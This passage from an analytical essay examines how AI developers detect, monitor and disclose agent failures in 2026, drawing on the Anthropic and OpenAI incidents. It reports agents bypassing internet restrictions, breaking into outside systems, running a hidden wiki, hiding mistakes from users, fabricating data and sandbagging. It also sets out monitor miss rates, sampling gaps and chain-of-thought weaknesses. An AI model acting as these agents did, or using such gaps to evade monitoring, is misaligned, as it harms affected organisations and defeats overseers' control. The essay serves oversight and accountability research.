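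To deal with a failure, developers have to record the event, flag it, understand the alert and respond sensibly. All four steps have to work, so a strong step can't make up for a weak one the way a strong layer can in a sandbox, where an agent has to get through every layer to escape. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work in only about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

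Outsiders often can't tell which step failed. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the US House of Representatives, Rep. Casar's office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned it that it was at risk of such an incident. If someone had, Anthropic would need a better way to get warnings to the right people as well as better monitors.

### Failures that left no record

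Software can log everything an agent does, but only if someone sets it up to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary from a security perspective, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its automated monitors did not cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

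An agent deleted jobs that were not its own, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It might not have noticed less visible damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

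Another gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but during this period they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone who wanted help with a known biological weapon.

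A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, just as they would have if all 50,000 contractors had followed the rules.

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

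Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That is plausible, since help with such a weapon would probably take weeks of sustained work. However, the search could find only the dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 recognized. Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

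In the same month that Anthropic closed this gap, it learned only through an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a digital key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it had given access to Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic's monitors caught in August

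Anthropic checks its internal agents with an online monitor that examines each action before the agent takes it and can block it. An offline monitor reads records afterward and picks out cases for people to review.

Business Today reports that Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. An online monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. An offline monitor flagged one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, and Anthropic sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

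Some of the blocked actions could have done serious damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialized processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The unlogged agents that deleted other jobs had skipped this kind of check.

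The August counts don't show how many dangerous actions the monitors missed. Suppose all 21,000 blocked decisions were dangerous. The monitor would have missed about 5% of dangerous actions if agents attempted 22,000 and 90% if they attempted 210,000, but Anthropic would have published the same count. The count also doesn't separate out false alarms, so a higher number could mean that agents attempted more dangerous actions, that the monitor caught a larger share of them, or that it blocked more harmless ones.

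The figure of 50 cases a week may also partly reflect how many cases the reviewers can read, since the August risk report gives the same figure for an earlier period. If so, it would stay at about 50 even if the number of serious problems doubled.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors cover all the reasoning that models produce in common agent harnesses, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitors have a 1 in 500 chance of sampling a single harmful action. If a run contains 500 harmful actions, each sampled independently, they have a 63% chance of sampling at least one.

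Anthropic similarly argues that it would catch a serious plot, because a model would have to think about the plot many times and a monitor would probably catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts this, partly because such thoughts might look like the milder misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. He also asks whether the company can be sure it would notice a plot, given that it overlooked the break-ins.

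A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and defeated it with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) judges that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would probably catch them planning it.

### Measuring misses with planted cases

A developer can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting cases for which the developer already knows the correct answer. If it plants 1,000 dangerous actions and the monitor catches 890, the monitor misses about 11% of actions like those. The developer can then start to estimate how many real dangerous actions got through.

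Anthropic has published a study of this kind on auto mode, a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, so the results are relevant to its internal monitoring as well as its product. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. Normally, Claude Code asks its user to approve a command before running it. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

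The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The study also suggests that human approval is a weak second layer of protection after the classifier. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch these as other dangerous commands. The numbers are small, but people seem to have struggled with many of the same commands as the classifier. A security specialist who reviews a few flagged cases would probably do better than a tired programmer, though even specialists can lose concentration if most alerts are false.

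As Willison points out, auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If Anthropic's internal monitor had the same miss rate and all its blocks in August were justified, about 2,600 dangerous actions would have got past it that month. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the miss rate may be higher for subtler ones. Many of the blocks may also have been false alarms, which would lower the estimate.

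The measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases testers plant. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with both the attacks it had shared with Anthropic and others Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. They could be harder to catch than natural failures, or easier because their purpose is clear.

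Planted cases therefore work best for measuring whether a monitor has improved at catching kinds of failure the developer can imagine. They would not have revealed the eleven-month gap unless someone had thought to plant a case on the contractors' platforms. A harmless test message sent there regularly could have exposed it much sooner.

### Reading the chain of thought

The same action can be innocent or dangerous depending on why a model takes it. An agent that deletes a log may be freeing up disk space or hiding what it has done. A monitor can't tell which from the action alone, but it may find the reason in the agent's chain of thought.

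METR found that the most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. None of the four companies it studied had a top model whose design allowed it to carry out a long sequence of reasoning steps without writing them down. A model planning something difficult would therefore have to write down much of its plan, where a monitor could read it. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning of these models, which date from early 2026, was likely to work.

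Training can undermine chain-of-thought monitoring. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a task, then cheats, and a grader lowers its score because of what it wrote. The model can improve its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns the second, its chain of thought no longer reveals the cheating, and the developer may think the model has stopped. Developers therefore try not to grade models on their chain of thought.

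In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had included the chain of thought by accident. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software, found other faults that had built up as the code grew messier, and added technical measures to make a repeat less likely. The lapse also matters for Anthropic's risk assessment, since the August report argues that the company's models probably cannot do much harm covertly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

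OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for catching deception. In the company's test of covert sandbagging, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but missed most of those made by Astra, the newer model. OpenAI had told both models to avoid detection, so the result does not establish that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. In a discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, OpenAI writes that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor."

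If this continues, developers will find it harder to check models' intentions just as the models' actions become more consequential. Developers would then have to rely more on records of what models do, and on sandboxes that contain a model regardless of what it is thinking.

### Problems that developers caught and fixed

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. It had apparently picked up the habit on tasks where someone had mentioned a reviewer, but it did this on other tasks too. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward that Anthropic intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had produced them.

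All four steps worked in this case, and Anthropic could fix the problem before the habits spread through months of further training. But it had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency toward reward hacking until late in training, and it built its later monitoring tools in response.

By spring, those tools were falling behind. Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after repair.

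The freeze was an expensive decision to put safety ahead of speed. But if more than one environment in ten needed repair, Anthropic's models had probably been learning from faulty ones for some time. Automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

Such faults can also weaken detection. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in simulations. Only a minority of the environments used to train Anthropic's ordinary models are flawed, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger than of how much harm the overlooked faults did.

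OpenAI has acted on worrying findings too. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorized to work in. OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model and gave up a flagship release because of it. Cancelling a release is stronger evidence of willingness to act than pausing tests, because it costs the company sales and gives its competitors an opportunity.

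Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were "a good first step." He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing."

### The training run of September 20

Less than three weeks later, an OpenAI agent in training got around the internet restrictions the company had tightened over the summer and reached a public chatbot. The agent's task was to identify who had published a blog post.

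The agent turned to the chatbot after its searches of the stored web pages failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent asked a test question and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris." It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four were about other ways to reach the web.

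A person at OpenAI was reviewing an alert within about 20 minutes of the first outside contact, whereas in July the company took nine days to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and it did not. Staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

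In its written safety argument for this training, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model was in fact able to reach the internet. Monitoring did detect this agent's attempt, but when OpenAI looked at other agents that had used the same route, it found that the monitor had rated some cases less severely than expected, according to Mediafax.

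People had also misread some alerts. When an agent's requests reached the internet but didn't return the information it was looking for, they sometimes concluded that the attempt to reach the internet had failed. They judged the attempt by whether it helped the agent, but containment had failed as soon as a request left the environment, and an attacker's first unsuccessful request is also the best time to stop it.

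OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model responsible. The scoring in that run had already penalized the behavior correctly, but this was not enough to prevent it.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after fixing the flaws it had found and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. The pause was short, but it covered the company's most valuable work.

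OpenAI was also still finding older failures. On June 18, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. By late October it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, up from dozens in September.

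A review like this can find only what OpenAI recorded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes as of October 22.

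## When a developer's own report can be believed

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. A reader can rely on a developer's report if the developer knows what happened, says what it knows, leaves out nothing material, reports in time for others to act, and uses terms consistently. A developer can fail to meet any of these conditions without lying.

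In July, Anthropic sincerely reported three incidents, but its search had missed a fourth. Such a report is only as reliable as the search behind it. In October, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company knew of no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. He at least made clear that this claim rested on a search, saying, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

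A company can also fail to report what some of its staff know because the people who speak for it don't know it. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of this or did not understand its significance. If one of those leaders had told a regulator in June that OpenAI's agents were not communicating with each other, the statement would have been false even though the leader believed it.

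Whether a report comes in time depends on who needs it. Someone whose password was stolen needs to hear within hours, while a legislator drafting a bill can wait weeks. A company that finishes its investigation before saying anything may give the legislator an excellent account but leave the person with the stolen password exposed in the meantime.

Omissions are harder to judge, because a report can be accurate about what it covers and still give the wrong impression. On September 4, 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over parts of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and discussed how to complete tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business). The activity began in May and lasted about two months, according to *OpenAI's AI agents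 secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August by searching the open web.

Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in and would not have belonged in its August report on the break-in. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but anyone who read the report to learn how OpenAI's agents had behaved over the summer would have missed two months of activity on someone else's website.

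*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. For example, the company had disclosed that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, a general warning that researchers can use but that doesn't help the owner of a wiki much. OpenAI also didn't tell Congress how many times its models had obtained unauthorized internet access during training or testing, a question Casar lists as unanswered in a follow-up letter. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the known cases are rare or routine.

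The wiki case also shows that what a company reports can depend on how it labels an incident. OpenAI treated the case as an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, but treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The break-in did far more damage, so some difference in treatment made sense, but the boundary is open to dispute. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the wiki activity a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. If a company decides case by case what counts as a security incident, its published total can fall even if its agents behave exactly as before.

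### Why a company would disclose bad news

Economists have studied when a firm will reveal unfavorable facts it could keep to itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave an optimistic answer. Suppose firms make products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know that it can.

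If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 50, so firms above 50 would gain by proving theirs. Buyers would then expect only 25 from the firms that were still silent, so those above 25 would prove theirs too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing. Because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality, practically every firm discloses.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this process stops early if the audience can't tell whether a firm has any evidence. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of having evidence about its quality, whatever that quality is. A firm without evidence has to stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a firm hiding unfavorable evidence.

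Let *x* be the quality at which a firm with evidence gains nothing by disclosing it. Buyers assume that a silent firm has the average quality of all silent firms, so *x* must equal that average. Of every 100 firms, 50 have no evidence, and their average quality is 50. Another *x*/2 firms have evidence of a quality below *x*, and their average is *x*/2. This gives:

*x* = (50 × 50 + *x*/2 × *x*/2) / (50 + *x*/2)

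The solution is about 41.4, so only firms with quality above about 41 disclose. About 71 of the 100 firms stay silent, and about 21 of those are hiding evidence. These 21 firms have an average quality of only about 21, but buyers treat them as if their quality were 41.

The cutoff depends on how likely the audience thinks a company is to have evidence. If they put the chance at 90% instead of 50%, the cutoff falls to about 24, and at 99% it falls to about 9. A company's silence is therefore harder to excuse when it has obviously looked for evidence.

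For AI developers, the equivalent of product quality is how safely a company runs its models, and the equivalent of buyers is its customers, regulators and the public. These outsiders face the uncertainty Dye describes. Before July, they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had searched its tests and found no break-ins, had found some and kept quiet, or had not searched.

Unlike Dye's firms, developers can choose whether to look for evidence. A company that expects to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to search, and searching is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day having its models review about 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behavior. By announcing the review, OpenAI has told its audience that it will have evidence, so people can now ask for the results.

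Disclosing a failure can bring subpoenas, help attackers and give rivals a selling point, so the assumption that disclosure does a firm no harm doesn't hold here. If disclosure hurt a firm as much as losing 10 points of quality, firms below 20 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had evidence. A firm at exactly 20 would do equally well either way, because disclosing would leave it with the equivalent of 10, and buyers would assume a silent firm was at 10.

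Developers can prove only some of their claims. Anthropic published the transcript of one of its break-ins, but nobody can prove that a company's overall risk is "low" the way a manufacturer can prove a product's weight. A company may also withhold the records it has. On September 2, Rep. Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Outsiders also can't draw conclusions from a developer's silence about an unreleased model they have never heard of.

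These economic models describe firms revealing good news, but their reasoning also applies to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. A firm gains from disclosure whenever the truth is better than what its audience would otherwise suspect. After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, people could easily have suspected other developers of something similar. When Anthropic published its own findings on July 30, it listed four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that Claude had reached the internet through an open path, without exploiting an unknown flaw.

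### What prompted the disclosures of 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | OpenAI's inquiry into a later attack on its own systems; Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 |
| Three incidents during tests (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two organizations it could reach | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure |
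| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August | Unclear | September 9 | Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | From May | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI's review of past activity after Hugging Face |
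| Six misalignment reports (OpenAI) | Preceding months | Preceding months | Unclear | September 16 | A reporting framework that OpenAI promised after the Reuters story |

Axios reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems during testing, but a search found no dates for that case.

In the cases with the clearest dates, developers usually took much longer to discover an incident than to disclose it. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in and one more to tell the public. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest incident in its July group and six days to publish. In these cases, the developer's ignorance was a bigger problem than its reluctance to speak. In the wiki and Medicare cases, however, OpenAI knew for weeks before it told the public or the Australian government.

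Many of these disclosures led to others, as the last column of the table shows. This is partly encouraging, since one company's candor can lead others to look for failures. But it also means that developers found several old failures only because someone had disclosed a newer one. The table includes only incidents that came to light, so it doesn't show what share of all incidents developers disclose.

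On September 5, the day after the Reuters story, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Eleven days later it published a reporting framework and six new reports. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes some of them. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that many copies of the model had added instructions to their working notes to hide mistakes from the user. Another model used a digital key it had found exposed online, failed to get the figures it wanted, and made them up.

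OpenAI prioritizes findings that reveal a new mechanism, a meaningful change in known behavior or a mistaken assumption about safety. These criteria suit researchers, but they won't show how often things go wrong, because repeats of a familiar failure get lower priority. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. For now, the process "remains internal and voluntary," the analyst Lian Jye Su told CBS News (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*), though he considers it a step in the right direction.

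### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the most complete public timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence. On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. By then it was early morning on June 19 in Australia.

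The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable," because the portal had repeatedly refused the agent access and the agent had found a way around this.

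OpenAI discovered the intrusion on August 11 but waited until September 10 to email Services Australia. It wrote at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, to an address the public can use to report security flaws. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. It also wrote that one of its models had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, so an attentive reader could tell that an intrusion had already happened.

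Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the afternoon of September 11. Staff spent the next working days checking whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on September 15. They rated the incident low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, and Albanese told the public on September 24.

The public announcement came 98 days after the intrusion. The agency heard nothing from OpenAI for the first 84 days, so OpenAI is responsible for most of the delay. It is also responsible for some of the remaining 14 days, because it sent its email to a public inbox. The email was accurate, but that was a poor way to tell a government that OpenAI's own agent had broken into its systems.

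The government also wanted control over when the breach became public. On September 18, a member of the responsible minister's staff saw news of OpenAI's new framework and asked whether the company would report the breach publicly. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A company may therefore stay silent partly because the organization its agent attacked wanted it to.

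According to the news reports that the staffer cited, OpenAI would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had met those deadlines, counting from August 11, it would have told the public by August 19 or August 27, two or three weeks before it told the agency.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from the parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon first apologized, then said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information."

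His explanation is believable, and when honest organizations report late, it is usually for this reason. Waiting for the facts makes sense before a public statement, but much less before a private warning. With an earlier warning, Services Australia could have used its own server logs to help establish what happened, and it could have closed the flaw a month sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates.

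Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. This counts in the company's favor, because it reported an embarrassing intrusion that it could probably have kept secret. It also means the Australian government depended on OpenAI to learn about an attack on its own systems.

### Commitments that change

The meaning of a developer's report that a model is below a capability threshold depends on what the developer has promised to do if a model crosses it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its protections weren't ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

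Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would favor less careful rivals has some force. If the rivals carry on, the careful company may lose its influence and the world may gain little time. Openly withdrawing a promise that a company no longer intends to keep also has some merit, because outsiders then know not to rely on it.

But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause is useful only if the developer keeps it when pausing would set it back, and Anthropic made its promise before that was the case. The condition about a lead also weakens the promise more than it may seem to, because if every leading developer adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when a pause might matter most.

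Developers have since stopped some of their work in response to bad news, without any such promise. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, whereas the 2023 pledge was supposed to take effect before anything went wrong.

Thresholds can change their meaning too, as the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold showed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's newer wording on novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise". He thinks this is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other ways a model might help. A reader who compares an old report with a new one may see the same conclusion in both and not realize that the test has become narrower. A developer could prevent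 this by reporting its result under both the old and new wording.

Mowshowitz now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, if a model technically crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to need much stronger reasons, especially when a decision about a particular model is pending.

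If he is right, the policies are still evidence of what a company worries about, but much weaker evidence of what it will do, because that depends on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

### Competition, share offerings and candor

Developers have commercial reasons to play down failures. A reported break-in can drive away customers, and a pause gives competitors time to catch up. A company that sells shares to the public also has a motive to emphasize speed to investors and caution to people worried about safety. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models were below the automated-research threshold, and in a later stock-market filing that they were above it.

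The change between the two documents doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on this motive. The company had newer models by then, and the filing also covered what it expected from its next ones. A share offering can also improve disclosure, because US investors can sue over material omissions in the offering documents. But those documents cover what matters to the value of the shares, which may not include a near miss that cost the company nothing.

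Still, companies have volunteered a lot of damaging information. Anthropic reported its July break-ins even though the first two organizations it reached hadn't noticed them. Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks he was wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. His approval assumes that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it."

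OpenAI made an even broader admission when it introduced its framework, writing that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." A company concerned only with sales would have little reason to publish that. OpenAI could benefit if the admission helped bring about a slowdown that applied to its rivals, but this would not make the statement insincere.

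The best evidence of a company's honesty is a disclosure it could safely have avoided, such as Anthropic's July findings or OpenAI's report to Services Australia. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is somewhat weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's package service and might have identified OpenAI on its own. OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident is weaker still, because it came only after Reuters had published the story. Companies evidently do sometimes disclose failures despite commercial pressure, but a company that has volunteered several may still be withholding others.

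### What employees have said

Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what a company knew and when. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but by Nolan's account the allegation was about executives, so the allegation and the denial could both be true. The company's first public statement did not say when it had learned of the incident.

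Anonymous accounts have been accurate before. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, who may or may not have been employees. They said OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained, which matches the timeline in the company's own report.

Others have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His claim is worth taking seriously because he worked at both companies, but it is a judgment about priorities, and colleagues who saw the same decisions could honestly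 disagree. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical employees, and those who stay may have jobs and shares to protect.

Specific claims are easier to check. In the wiki case, the outside researchers found signs that OpenAI employees had visited the site after the agents' activity. If those visits took place before the Reuters story, they support the employees' claim that people inside the company already knew, but they don't show whether executives told anyone to keep quiet.

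## Outside reviewers and legal duties to report

Employees who speak out take a personal risk, and each has seen only part of the company. Outside reviewers can be more systematic, but the developer usually decides who they are, what they see and what they may publish. Laws can remove the developer's control over some of these decisions.

### What each kind of access can check

An outsider who reads a published report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it. This check shows how carefully the developer reasons, but not whether the evidence is correct or complete.

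A reviewer with access to private evidence, such as the unredacted report and the data behind it, can also see what the public version leaves out. This is the most direct check on whether a developer reports what it knows. This access allowed METR to conclude in November that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up. But the reviewer still depends on what the developer measured and recorded.

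Outside testing checks whether the developer's own tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities. Anyone can test a downloadable model without permission. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without company involvement. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, and it reveals little about containment unless the tester may also attack the sandbox and the monitors.

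Interviews with staff are especially useful for finding out whether a developer notices failures in time. A log can show that an alert went off and the run continued, but someone has to explain why nobody stopped it. Staff may be more open if their managers aren't listening. The Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published by NDTV, reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

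Investigators of an incident can check all four premises of the argument for trust. They can establish what the tests missed, which boundary failed, who noticed and when, and whether the company's account matches its records. However, an investigation covers only one case, and only the questions the investigators may ask. METR and Redwood Research could examine what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

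### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also supplied private information about the models' abilities and rate of improvement, and about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model at release, so its work also covered models the public could not use.

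METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the means to do this, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

METR assessed the means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did well on software work that is easy to check. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, which a rogue deployment would need if people were looking for it.

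The evidence about motive came mainly from real behavior. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of misbehavior by agents, including cheating and exceeding their instructions. METR drew these from published system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much the agent did to avoid detection. Agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

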